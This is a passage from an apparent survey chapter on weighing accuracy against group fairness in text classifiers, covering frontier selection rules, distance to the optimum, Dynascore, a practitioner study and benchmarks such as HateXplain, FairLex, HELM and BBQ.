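Giving less weight to the majority gender is not on the frontier, because giving more weight to the minority gender was both more accurate and fairer. The other three methods are on the frontier. Giving equal weight to every combination is 7.7 points less accurate than giving more weight to the minority gender, and its gap is only 0.8 points smaller. Few developers would accept that exchange, but the frontier does not exclude it. A classifier that gives every text the same label is perfectly fair, so it is also on the frontier unless a more accurate model is perfectly fair too.

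Noise affects which models are on the frontier. The methods that give extra weight to the minority gender and equal weight within occupations differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy and 0.2 points in gap. Across five random seeds, the standard deviations of these scores were between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so one method might well dominate the other in another run.

### A minimum level on one score

The simplest way to choose from the frontier is to set a minimum for one score and take the model with the best result on the other. In their paper on *fairlib*, a software library for debiasing experiments, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with two methods on the Bias in Bios dataset. INLP repeatedly deletes information about gender from the model's representation of a text, while FairSCL adds terms to the training loss. Both have a setting that controls how strongly they debias.

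The ranking of INLP and FairSCL depends on which score has a required minimum. If the model must be at least 70% accurate, the fairest version of INLP scores about 0.95 on fairness and the fairest version of FairSCL about 0.89. If it must instead score at least 0.96 on fairness, FairSCL is more accurate, at about 53% compared with about 49% for INLP.

A minimum makes sense when it comes from outside the experiment, such as from a legal rule or the number of false alarms that a team of moderators can review. Otherwise, the number is arbitrary. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) allowed accuracy to fall up to two points below the best earlier method. For the biographies, this set a minimum of 73.7% on the development data (the texts used for tuning). A model with 73.6% would have been rejected however fair it was, and extra accuracy above the minimum made no difference to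 the choice.

### Distance to the optimum

*Balancing out Bias* also brought a rule from engineering into research on fair text classification. Distance to the optimum (DTO) treats a model's two scores as a point on a graph and measures the straight line to an ideal point. If the model has accuracy a and fairness f, and the ideal point is (A, F), then

DTO = √((A − a)² + (F − f)²).

Fairness is usually defined as 1 minus the gap, so higher is better for both scores, while a lower DTO is better. As long as no model exceeds the ideal point on either score, improving one score without lowering the other always reduces DTO, so the model with the smallest DTO is on the frontier.

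Which frontier model has the smallest DTO depends on the ideal point. Take two invented models, G and H:

| Model | Accuracy | Fairness | Distance from (1, 1) | Distance from (0.82, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.361 | 0.233 |

G is closer to (1, 1), but H is closer to (0.82, 1). This is because DTO squares each shortfall, so a given loss matters more when the model is already far from the ideal. Measured from perfect accuracy, H's squared shortfall in accuracy is 0.058 larger than G's, which outweighs H's 0.050 advantage in fairness. Measured from 82% accuracy, it is only 0.014 larger, which is less than the fairness advantage.

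Both ideal points are defensible. An accuracy of 1 is perfect, but 0.82 may be the model's accuracy before debiasing, which debiasing methods rarely exceed. Han and colleagues proved in 2023 that if two models are equally far from an ideal point, raising that point's accuracy always favours the more accurate model. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) sets the ideal point at the highest performance and fairness that any model could theoretically achieve, while Eshuijs and colleagues set it at the best value of each score among the models they tested.

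An ideal point based on the best results in a comparison moves whenever someone adds a better model. *Balancing out Bias* divides each model's accuracy and fairness by the best values in the comparison, then measures the distance to (1, 1), or DTO. In a comparison of four models on the biographies, giving men and women equal total weight in training had a DTO of 0.089, slightly better than the 0.092 for giving every combination of occupation and gender equal weight. A larger comparison in the same paper includes a model that raises the best fairness score from 92.6% to 94.4%. The first method's DTO is then 0.106 and the second's is 0.095, so their order reverses although neither model has changed. The ordinary model's DTO also rises, from 0.093 to 0.110.

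DTO scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same ideal point. The choice of ideal point can also affect which model a developer gets, because some researchers use DTO to decide when to stop training, as in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022).

### Four debiasing methods under seven rules

Han and colleagues (2023) tested how much the selection rule matters. They used biographies labelled by gender and by whether the person's home country is wealthy, which makes four groups. They compared INLP with three methods that train the classifier against an adversary, which is a second model trained to predict the person's group from the classifier's representation of the text. ADV uses one adversary, DADV uses several that must rely on different clues, and A-ADV also gives the adversary the person's true occupation.

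Each method has many versions, which differ in how strongly they debias. The researchers used seven rules to pick a version of each method on development data, then scored the chosen versions on test data by their DTO from (1, 1), multiplied by 100. Four of the rules set a limit relative to the ordinary model, which scored 82% on accuracy and 58% on fairness. The lowest DTO in each row is in bold.

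| Rule for picking the version | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
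| Highest fairness with accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

A-ADV ranks first under three rules, DADV under two, and INLP and ADV under one each. A researcher who wanted to promote any of the four could choose a defensible rule that ranks it first.

Some of these wins mean little. Picking each method's most accurate version selects versions with hardly any debiasing. These are all between 81.3% and 81.5% accurate, and INLP wins because its version happens to be three or four points fairer. Picking each method's fairest version selects heavily debiased versions, even if they are inaccurate. INLP's fairest version had a perfect fairness score but was 29.8% accurate. Professors make up 29.9% of the training data, so this version probably labels everybody a professor.

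Ranking by DTO can also conflict with the aim of the rule used to pick the versions. When accuracy could fall by up to 10 points, the selected version of DADV had a fairness score of 67.0% and an accuracy of 74.2%, while the selected version of ADV had a fairness score of 64.5% and an accuracy of 79.1%. ADV ranks higher because its DTO is lower, but a developer who wanted the fairest model within the accuracy limit would choose DADV.

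The choice of ideal point also affects the ranking. If the versions in the first row are scored from (0.82, 1) instead of (1, 1), ADV comes first with 23.8, followed by A-ADV with 24.5 and DADV with 24.8. These differences are small compared with the noise, since the accuracies of the three adversarial models in that row had standard deviations of about 5 points across repeated runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the rule matters than that any of the three methods is best.

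### Area under the trade-off curve

*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) objects that comparing methods at a single point implicitly fixes one trade-off between performance and fairness. Han and colleagues proposed comparing whole curves instead. A researcher runs a method at many strengths, plots the accuracy and fairness of each version, keeps those on the frontier, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the method generally offers more fairness at a given accuracy.

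On the biographies, DADV scored 44.5, A-ADV 44.0, ADV 43.6 and INLP 39.8. This ranking doesn't depend on picking one version of each method. Moving the ideal point doesn't change it, because that adds the same amount to every method's distance from the ideal curve. However, the curves for DADV and A-ADV cross, so each is better over part of the range. A developer cannot use the half-point difference in area to determine which method is better at the accuracy they need.

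The area also includes parts of the curve that nobody would use, such as models that are 30% accurate. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using a partial area, for example only where accuracy is above 49%. This solves the problem, but someone again has to choose a minimum level.

Adding another version of a method can enlarge the area but never shrink it, so a method can look better just because its developers tried more settings. For this reason, Sakata and Fukuchi gave each method ten settings in their experiments on face images and tabular records. They also calculated a second area from the dominated versions, which the usual measure ignores. Without this second area, a method with five good settings and five bad ones could score as well as a method with ten good ones.

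Many studies measure the area from a reference point, a pair of poor scores that serves as the bottom corner of the graph. Moving that corner can change the winner. Suppose that G and H are the only versions of two competing methods, so that each area is a single rectangle:

| Reference point (accuracy, fairness) | G's area | H's area |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.064 | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060 |
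| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.32 × 0.10 = 0.032 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 |

There is no standard reference point. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) sets it at 1 for both error and unfairness. *FairRF* (2026) takes the worst value of each metric on any of the frontiers and adds 0.5. Sakata and Fukuchi rescale all results by the extremes among the methods they compare and put the point slightly beyond the worst, so adding a method can change the scores of the others. They also tested how rankings change as the point moves. Du and colleagues chose a point that favours fairness because they found the fairness loss harder to reduce than the prediction loss.

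*First-See-Then-Design* also measures how much fairer one method is than another at the same level of performance, which is easier to interpret. A developer who needs 75% accuracy could look up the difference in fairness at that level and ignore the rest of the curve.

The area is most useful in research papers that compare methods. A platform has to deploy one model, so even after picking the method with the largest area, it still has to choose among the versions on that method's frontier.

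### Weighted sums

A weighted sum states the exchange between the two scores openly:

score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × fairness.

With equal weights, G scores 0.76 and H scores 0.75. G ranks higher whenever accuracy has more than about 45% of the weight. In a weighted sum, unlike in DTO, a point of accuracy is always worth the same number of points of fairness, however good the model already is.

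Ranking models by a weighted average of the two scores can rule out balanced models. Suppose three models have accuracy and fairness of (0.90, 0.60), (0.74, 0.74) and (0.60, 0.90). All three are on the frontier, but no weights put the middle model first. At equal weights it scores 0.74 and the other two score 0.75, and any other weights raise one of those two above 0.75. DTO from (1, 1) ranks the middle model first, with a distance of 0.37 compared with 0.41 for the other two.

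The units also matter. If the models' accuracies range from 50% to 90% but their fairness scores only from 93% to 94%, accuracy will determine the ranking even with equal weights. A leaderboard that combines several metrics therefore needs to put them on a common scale.

### How Dynascore sets an exchange rate

Dynascore, the ranking score on the Dynaboard platform, combines five metrics: performance (F1 for the classification tasks), speed, memory use, robustness to typing errors and paraphrases, and fairness, measured as the share of predictions that stay the same after identity swaps. Ma and colleagues drew on economics to convert each metric to a common scale, points of performance, before adding them up.

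The conversion relies on the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good that a consumer would give up for one more unit of another and be equally satisfied. If people give up 0.5 gigabytes of saved memory for one more point of accuracy, each gigabyte is worth two points. Ma and colleagues had no data on what users would give up, so they estimated the rate from the models on the leaderboard:

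1. Express each metric so that more is better, for example by subtracting the memory used from the 16 gigabytes available.
2. Sort the models by performance.
3. For each pair of neighbours in this order, divide the difference in the metric by the difference in performance, and ignore the sign.
4. Average these ratios to get the metric's exchange rate.

The score is then

Dynascore = sum over all metrics of (weight × metric / exchange rate),

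where performance has an exchange rate of 1. By default performance has half the weight, and the other four metrics have 12.5% each. Ma and colleagues rejected equal weights for all five because these would favour degenerate models that are fast and small but useless. They also rejected z-scores, a common method that measures how many standard deviations each result is from the average. On hate speech, z-scores would have put T5, with an F1 of 76.6, below a classifier that always gives the same answer and has an F1 of 54.7, because T5 uses an unusually large amount of memory.

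Dynascore has a similar problem on sentiment. FastText, an older and simpler model, has an F1 of 53.32, compared with 35.93 for the constant classifier, but the constant classifier has the higher Dynascore, 57.94 to 57.39. FastText's lead in F1 gives it 8.7 points after weighting. By the published figures, it loses about 5.0 points on fairness and 3.9 on robustness, since the constant classifier scores 100 on both, and another 0.3 on speed and memory.

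The result is sensitive to the default weights. If performance had about 52% of the weight instead of 50%, and the other metrics still shared the rest equally, FastText would overtake the constant classifier.

### Whether existing models can put a price on fairness

The exchange rate for fairness on the sentiment task follows from the differences between neighbouring models:

| Neighbouring models | Difference in F1 | Difference in fairness | Ratio |
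|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and RoBERTa | 2.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa and T5 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| T5 and ALBERT | 2.59 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| ALBERT and BERT | 1.90 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| BERT and FastText | 15.39 | 14.97 | 0.97 |
| FastText and constant classifier | 17.39 | 21.48 | 1.24 |

The average ratio is about 0.54, so with the default weights, one point of fairness is worth about half a point of F1. Removing two weak models, FastText and the constant classifier, from the leaderboard would lower the average to about 0.25 and make a point of fairness worth a full point of F1, even if people valued fairness the same as before. Even among the five stronger models, most of the sum of the ratios comes from RoBERTa and T5, whose F1 scores differ by only half a point.

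In four of the six pairs, the model with the higher F1 is also the fairer one, so its developers gave up no fairness for performance. For such pairs, Ma and colleagues assume that, with utility held constant, the gain in performance would have come with a loss on the other metric. They say that the estimates are better when this assumption isn't needed. Under the assumption, the estimate would be the same if the model with the higher F1 had been less fair by the same amount, so it isn't evidence of a trade between the two.

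Where a trade-off does appear, it is weak evidence of anyone's preferences. The developers of ALBERT and BERT didn't design them for Dynaboard's identity swaps, so the 0.15-point difference between them is an accident of training. A point of fairness is also worth more under the formula the less the models' fairness scores differ. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that if all models have the same fairness score, the formula makes fairness infinitely valuable.

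Better data on developers' choices would not fully solve the problem, because those choices show how much developers value fairness, not how much the errors harm the people whose comments a classifier labels.

Ma and colleagues reply that the exchange rates are only a starting point and that users should set the weights. In their announcement of the platform, they say there is no single correct way to rank models. Users can change the weights, which has the same effect as changing the exchange rate, and watch the ranking update. If a user doubles the weight on fairness, a model must gain twice as much performance to make up for the same loss of fairness. In the paper, Ma and colleagues also ask developers not to quote a Dynascore out of context, and to give the dataset, the weights and the time whenever they report one.

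Letting users set the weights answers the objection that Dynascore imposes one set of values, but the weights are hard to choose. Someone who sets the weight on fairness to 12.5% cannot tell how much performance they are giving up for a point of fairness, because the exchange rate changes as models join the leaderboard. A direct question would be easier to answer, such as how many extra missed insults a platform would accept to avoid one wrongful flag on a comment about Muslims. Many users will also keep the default weights, so those still need their own justification.

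### How practitioners chose among three toxicity classifiers

Choosing weights requires people to know how much they care about each score. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) studied what 24 machine learning practitioners did when they saw one kind of score at a time. The participants imagined launching a social media platform and having to deploy one of three toxicity classifiers, all versions of BERT trained on the Jigsaw comments.

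| Model | Training aim | Balanced accuracy | Predictions unchanged by identity swaps | Average difference in balanced accuracy for minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy | 89.6% | 49.7% | 6.0 points |
| B | Same prediction for similar texts | 88.3% | 73.6% | 4.5 points |
| C | High accuracy for every group | 88.3% | 72.3% | 4.6 points |

Choosing among these models by DTO still requires deciding which fairness score to use. If fairness is 1 minus the difference for minority groups, A is closest to (1, 1), at a distance of 0.120, against about 0.126 for B and C. If fairness is the share of unchanged predictions, B is closest at 0.289 and A is much farther away at 0.514.

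Instead of this summary table, the participants saw accuracy figures for each model, then accuracy on comments that mention particular groups, then the models' labels for a few sentences with different identity words. Finally, they ran ten tests of their own. After each stage they chose a model to deploy.

| After seeing | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 4% | 8% |
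| Accuracy by group | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Sentences with identity words swapped | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Results of their own tests | 38% | 46% | 17% |

At each of the first three stages, the most popular model was the one trained for the measure shown. Most practitioners who initially chose model A wanted to catch as much abuse as possible, and one said they would "rather overpredict toxicity than underpredict". After seeing results by group, many of those who switched to model C worried about harmless comments that mention minorities being wrongly flagged.

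Ten participants still preferred A after seeing the group results, and all of them cited its ability to catch toxic comments. On comments containing words such as "black" or "African American", A caught 94.2% of the toxic ones but wrongly flagged 40.5% of the harmless ones. Some participants may have knowingly accepted the false positives in order to catch abuse, but Ashktorab and colleagues think the display did not make the unfairness clear enough. They recommend also showing how far each model departs from equalized odds.

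Participants disagreed about the swapped sentences for a different reason. Most chose B because its labels stayed the same when the identity word changed. But one participant pointed out that B had labeled every sentence harmless, and thought most were slightly toxic. Consistent labels are an advantage only if they are correct, and these examples had no agreed correct answer.

Everyone saw the information in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of each kind of score from the effect of seeing it last. The percentages are also imprecise, since they come from 24 people making an imaginary decision. A stronger test would vary the order and show some participants all the scores at once. Participants disagreed even after seeing every kind of score, with 11 choosing B, nine choosing A and four choosing C.

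## How benchmarks that measure both are built and reported

The 24 practitioners who compared three toxicity classifiers changed their choice of model when the display changed. The designers of a public benchmark decide what its display contains, and they make most of the important choices before anyone runs a model.

### Design choices, in order

Benchmark designers first choose the task, which determines which errors do harm. A toxicity benchmark needs correct labels for both harmless and toxic comments, because wrongful flags and missed abuse hurt different people. The designers then choose which groups to compare. Even a large gap between groups will not appear in the results if nobody labelled the attribute that distinguishes them.

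Group labels can come from the authors' own statements, from guesses by software or raters, or from raters who record which groups a text mentions. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 30% of texts by one group and 10% of texts by another, equally large group, and that dialect-guessing software puts a random fifth of each group's texts in the wrong group. The measured error rates are then

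0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

A benchmark that uses software to infer group membership should report how often the software is wrong, because these errors shrink the measured gap between groups. For two groups of equal size, if the software misplaces a share r of each, the measured gap is (1 − 2r) times the true one. For example, if it misplaces 20% of each group, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 12.

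The number of test comments about each group depends on how the designers sample. If they draw 1,000 comments at random, 5% mention a group, and a quarter of those are toxic, the test has about 12 toxic comments that mention the group. A true positive rate near 90% then has a margin of error of about 17 points. Designers can instead draw a fixed number of toxic and harmless comments for each group. Overall accuracy on such a sample no longer matches accuracy on a platform's real comments, but designers can correct for this by weighting each group and class by its real share.

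The last two choices are the fairness measure and the display. The table shows how three benchmarks dealt with all six.

| Choice | HateXplain | FairLex | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Label posts as hateful, offensive or normal | Predict outcomes, issues or severity in court cases | Six kinds of task, including toxicity detection |
| Groups | Communities that posts target | Parties, regions, languages, areas of law | People mentioned, dialects |
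| Source of labels | Raters | Court records and case texts | Word lists, and dataset labels where they exist |
| Group sizes | The ten most often targeted communities | Whatever the courts' records contain | Vary by dataset |
| Fairness measure | Three AUCs by community | Spread across groups, and the worst group | Accuracy on the worst version of a text, and gaps between groups |
| Display | Performance, bias and explanations | Average, spread and worst group | Up to seven kinds of metric for each scenario |

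### HateXplain

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain* to test a hate speech classifier's performance, its bias, and whether it relies on the words that people find hateful. They collected 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab. Three crowdworkers labeled each post, named the communities it targeted, and highlighted the words that justified a label of hateful or offensive. Mathew and colleagues left out the 919 posts on which the three workers each chose a different label.

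Their bias scores are the AUCs from the Jigsaw contest, combined by the same generalized mean with p = −5. They measured explanations partly by token F1, which is high when the words that most influence the model are the ones the crowdworkers highlighted. The table compares an ordinary BERT classifier with two models that also learned from the highlighted words, a BERT classifier and a BiRNN (a smaller, older kind of network).

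| Model | Accuracy | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.497 |
| BERT with highlighted words | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.411 |
| BiRNN with highlighted words | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 | 0.506 |

Training BERT on the highlighted words as well barely changed its accuracy but raised its subgroup AUC by 4.5 points and its BPSN AUC by 3.6. A low BPSN AUC is a sign of wrongful flags, so the second gain suggests fewer of them. Judged by accuracy alone, the extra training would have seemed nearly useless. However, the words that most influenced BERT matched people's choices less well after this training, and the least accurate of the three models matched them best. Explanations that look right are therefore poor evidence that a model treats groups fairly.

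None of these columns shows that Gab supplied 88% of the hateful posts in the data and Twitter supplied 74% of the normal ones. A classifier could gain accuracy by recognising each site's style, but it would lose that advantage on a platform where all the posts share one style.

### FairLex

In *FairLex* (2022), Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues assembled court cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the United States Supreme Court, the Swiss federal court and Chinese criminal courts. The cases are in English, German, French, Italian and Chinese. The tasks differ by court. For example, a model predicts whether the Swiss court approved or dismissed a request, but for the Chinese cases it predicts how severe the sentence was.

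The groups are chosen to suit each court, and many fall outside the usual lists of identities. They are based on attributes such as the gender of Chinese defendants, the age of applicants to the European court, the region of a Swiss court and the language of its judgment. Designers who use court records can get labels for such attributes easily, but have to accept the group sizes found in the records. For example, about 50,000 of the 85,000 Swiss cases are in German and about 4,000 are in Italian.

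Chalkidis and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each group, then reported the average, the standard deviation across groups and the lowest score. Reporting the average with the spread makes levelling down easy to see, because a method that narrows the spread by harming the best-served groups also lowers the average. They compared ordinary training with several methods designed to protect poorly served groups. Gaps between groups were common, and none of the methods reduced them consistently. They tested the models on cases later than those in the training data, as a court or law firm would use them, so some of the gaps may reflect changes over time in the law or the mix of cases.

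### HELM and its 98 measurements

HELM, a broad benchmark of language models built by the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University, covers far more tasks. Its designers first listed what they would like to measure, then chose what was feasible, so that readers could see what was missing. A scenario in HELM is a combination of a task, a type of text and a language, such as toxicity detection in English comments. Liang and colleagues selected 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typing errors, fairness, bias in generated text, toxicity of generated text, and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations, or 87.5%. They deliberately used the same scenarios for every metric, rather than following the usual practice of measuring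 accuracy on one dataset and toxicity or bias on another.

HELM also made models easier to compare. Before it, the average model in the comparison had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96%. It also gave every model the same simple prompt with five worked examples. This matters because the details of a prompt can move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. But a shared prompt suits some models better than others, and Liang and colleagues warn that a model with poor results in HELM may do well in another setting.

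The evaluation took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, and about 17.4 million queries, or roughly 3,500 per run. The commercial models cost $38,001 to run, and the open models took about 19,500 GPU hours.

### What HELM's successors kept

A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite* (2023), called the original benchmark elegant but "quite heavyweight". The new one covered only capabilities. It dropped several measurements, for different reasons:

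- They stopped altering texts to test robustness and fairness, because the simple scores they had used for these were well correlated with accuracy.
- They stopped measuring calibration, because many newer models did not give outsiders access to their probabilities.
- They ran each test with one random choice of worked examples instead of three. They accepted noisier individual results and hoped that the totals would remain stable.
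- They removed a document-retrieval test because it cost too much.

HELM Lite dropped both toxicity detection and the fairness score, and left safety to a separate benchmark. Its nine datasets test question answering, mathematics, law, medicine and translation.

The correlation between accuracy and fairness is a weak reason to drop fairness, since part of it follows from how HELM defined its fairness score. Even when the correlation across models is strong, individual models can be large exceptions. On a test of questions about stories, the score of one of the original HELM's most accurate models fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when Liang and colleagues made small changes to the text. That test measured robustness, but the argument for dropping robustness was the same.

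*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is a safety benchmark that combines five existing tests and reports results for 24 models. Four of the tests concern harmful requests, and language models grade the answers. The fifth, BBQ, concerns stereotypes and is the only one that compares how a model treats different groups. A model's final score is the average of the five, so a ten-point gain on BBQ raises it by two points.

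*HELM Capabilities* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) covers knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics with five tests chosen for their difficulty, recency and quality. For each test, it reports accuracy or a grade from other language models, but no fairness measure.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Measure of unequal treatment | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Seven kinds of metric | Worst-version accuracy, gaps by group, bias in generated text | Share of other models beaten |
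| HELM Lite (2023) | Accuracy and similar scores | None | Share of other models beaten |
| HELM Safety (2024) | Harmlessness, and accuracy on BBQ | BBQ | Average score |
| HELM Capabilities (2025) | Accuracy and graded answers | None | Average score |

Over three years, HELM went from one benchmark that scored accuracy and fairness on the same task to separate benchmarks for capability and safety, the arrangement it was designed to replace. Readers can still look up a model in both, but neither shows how evenly the model's errors on a given task fall across groups.

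HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available and still accept widely used models and datasets into the code, but they add no new features to the code and no new evaluations to the leaderboards. Older results will become harder to reproduce as companies withdraw models or change how outsiders connect to them. The project's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists bias and toxicity among the metrics the software supports, so other researchers could use the software to run their own joint evaluations.

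### Cost and coverage

HELM Lite saved money by measuring fewer things, and some of those cuts were hard to avoid. A benchmark with 1,000 texts, two altered copies of each and three random choices of worked examples needs 9,000 answers from every model. With only the original texts and one choice of examples, it needs 1,000.

Unlike tests on altered copies of the texts, error rates by group require no extra answers from the model. Once each text has a group label, anyone can calculate the rates from the predictions that produced the accuracy score. The designers pay for labelling once, whereas altered copies add to the cost of testing every new model. HELM publishes each prompt and answer, so outsiders can add group labels later and calculate the rates themselves. Designers with a small budget should therefore give up altered copies before group labels.

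A newer way to save money could hide unfairness. In June 2025, Stanford CRFM added adaptive testing to HELM, which picks the most informative questions for each model instead of asking all of them. It relies on the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

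The researchers estimated the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions from the answers of 183 language models. On Civil Comments, the source of the comments in the Jigsaw contest, the models' ability and average score had a correlation of 0.99 and produced the same ranking.

That close agreement is a limitation for fairness. On a fixed set of questions, the Rasch estimate of ability depends only on how many answers are correct. The invented classifiers A and B make the same number of mistakes, so they would get the same estimate even though B's errors are uneven.

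Estimating ability separately for each group would expose B, but not a fault that most models share. If nearly all models flag harmless comments about Muslims, the procedure will rate those comments as difficult. A new model with the same fault then loses little for flagging them, and its estimated ability looks the same for every religion. An adaptive fairness test would need difficulty ratings from another source, such as human readers.

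### BBQ and developers' system cards

The Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering), or BBQ, has become a common test of bias in language models. Parrish and colleagues (2021) wrote its templates by hand around documented stereotypes, and the templates produce 58,492 questions. In one question that Kaiyom and colleagues describe, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who planted the bomb. It can name either person or answer that it doesn't know.

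Each question comes in two forms. In the ambiguous form, the text does not give enough information to answer, so "don't know" is correct. In the other form, an added sentence gives the answer, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it. The ambiguous form shows whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and the other shows whether it ignores evidence.

Parrish and colleagues calculate a bias score from the answers that name a person:

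s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person) − 1.

The quantity s is 1 if every answer that names someone fits the stereotype, −1 if every one goes against it, and 0 if they are evenly split. For ambiguous questions, the score is s times the error rate, so a model that rarely names anyone scores near zero.

Suppose models J and K each answer 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions correctly, so both are 90% accurate. Half of J's 100 errors fit the stereotype, so its bias score is 0. Of K's 100 errors, 95 fit the stereotype and 5 do not, so s is 0.9 and its bias score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. HELM Safety uses accuracy as its main measure for BBQ, so J and K would get the same main score, although Kaiyom and colleagues also list a bias score for the test.

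Accuracy on the two forms can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), the safety report that accompanied the model, compares an early version, o1-preview, with the older GPT-4o:

| Model | Questions with a clear answer | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 97% |
| o1-preview | 94% | 63% |

The better model is o1-preview in the first column and GPT-4o in the second. With equal weights, the averages are 84.5% and 78.5%, which don't show each model's strength and weakness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports the test more fully, with accuracy and bias scores for both forms of question.

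Such tables show accuracy and bias side by side, but only for BBQ, not for tasks such as toxicity detection. BBQ's categories also follow American anti-discrimination law. Its questions have been public for years, so recent models may have been trained on them.

Surveys suggest that even this much reporting is uneven. A review by Röttger and colleagues, cited by Kaiyom and colleagues, found that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them as of March 2024. The scores from Reuel and colleagues showed that developers' reports also tend to give little detail on bias.

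### A checklist for fairness scores

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues give a checklist for anyone who reports a fairness score. It has five items, and the invented classifiers A and B show how to fill it in:

1. The dataset's statistics, including how classes and groups combine. The test set has 50 toxic and 150 harmless comments that mention the group, and 100 toxic and 700 harmless comments that do not.
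2. The metric. Here it is the share of comments labelled correctly, calculated separately for toxic and harmless comments. Equal shares in both classes amount to equalized odds.
3. The basic unit (score, gap or ratio). Here it is the score.
4. The rule for combining groups, with a reason. Here it is the highest score minus the lowest, because with two groups this is the difference that readers will want to know.
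5. The rule for combining classes, with a reason. Here it is the quadratic mean, so that equal treatment of toxic comments cannot cancel out much of a large gap on harmless ones.

The result is 0 for A and 22.6 points for B. A reader needs the checklist to know what 22.6 means and to compare it with another paper's figure.

For the third item, a paper should print the formula, because a "gap from the average" depends on which average the paper uses. For B's harmless comments, the midpoint of the two groups' scores is 80%, and the largest gap from it is 16 points. The score for all harmless comments together is 90.4%, and the largest gap from that is 26.4 points.

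### What else a report needs

Han and colleagues designed the checklist for the fairness score alone, so it leaves out accuracy. It also leaves out margins of error. A short table can add both. Each difference in the table is the group's rate minus the rate for other comments, in percentage points, with a 95% margin of error.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% ± 2 | 90% ± 2 |
| Difference in true positive rate | 0 ± 10 | 0 ± 11 |
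| Difference in false positive rate | 0 ± 5 | +32 ± 8 |
| Difference in precision | +19 ± 13 | −31 ± 13 |

Readers can use the table to distinguish B's clear fault from possible gaps that the test is too small to rule out. The margins of error account only for the choice of test comments, so the report should also give the number of training runs and how much the results varied between them.

Language models used as classifiers also sometimes refuse to label a text. Kaiyom and colleagues tried several models as graders of harmful answers, using the most troublesome combination of model and test. GPT-4o graded every answer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded 72.8% and refused many of the rest. They also cite another team's finding that GPT-4o refused to label toxic content 2% of the time and a Gemini model 51.9%.

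The way a benchmark counts refusals can create or remove a gap between groups. Suppose a model refuses to label 30% of the toxic comments about one group, perhaps because they contain slurs, and 10% of other toxic comments, and labels all the rest correctly. If the benchmark leaves out refusals, the true positive rate is 100% for both. If it counts them as misses, the rates are 70% and 90%. A platform that lets unlabelled comments through would catch toxic comments at these lower rates. Reports should therefore give the refusal rate for each group and explain how it affects the other figures.

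The report should also give the prompt, the exact version of the model and the method of extracting its answer. *HELM Capabilities*, from Stanford CRFM, compared published results for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on one knowledge test and found four different scores, depending on who ran the test: 51.4%, 55.3%, 58.1% and 71.6%. If accuracy can vary by 20 points between set-ups, a five-point gap between groups means little unless both groups' texts were tested with the same set-up.

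A scoring script can miss a model's answer because of its formatting. On another test in the same benchmark, the prompt gave models a sentence to put their answer in, but they added bold type or other formatting that the official script did not recognise, so the researchers rewrote the script. If a toxicity classifier formatted its answers differently for comments containing another language or dialect, a similar failure would look like a gap between groups.

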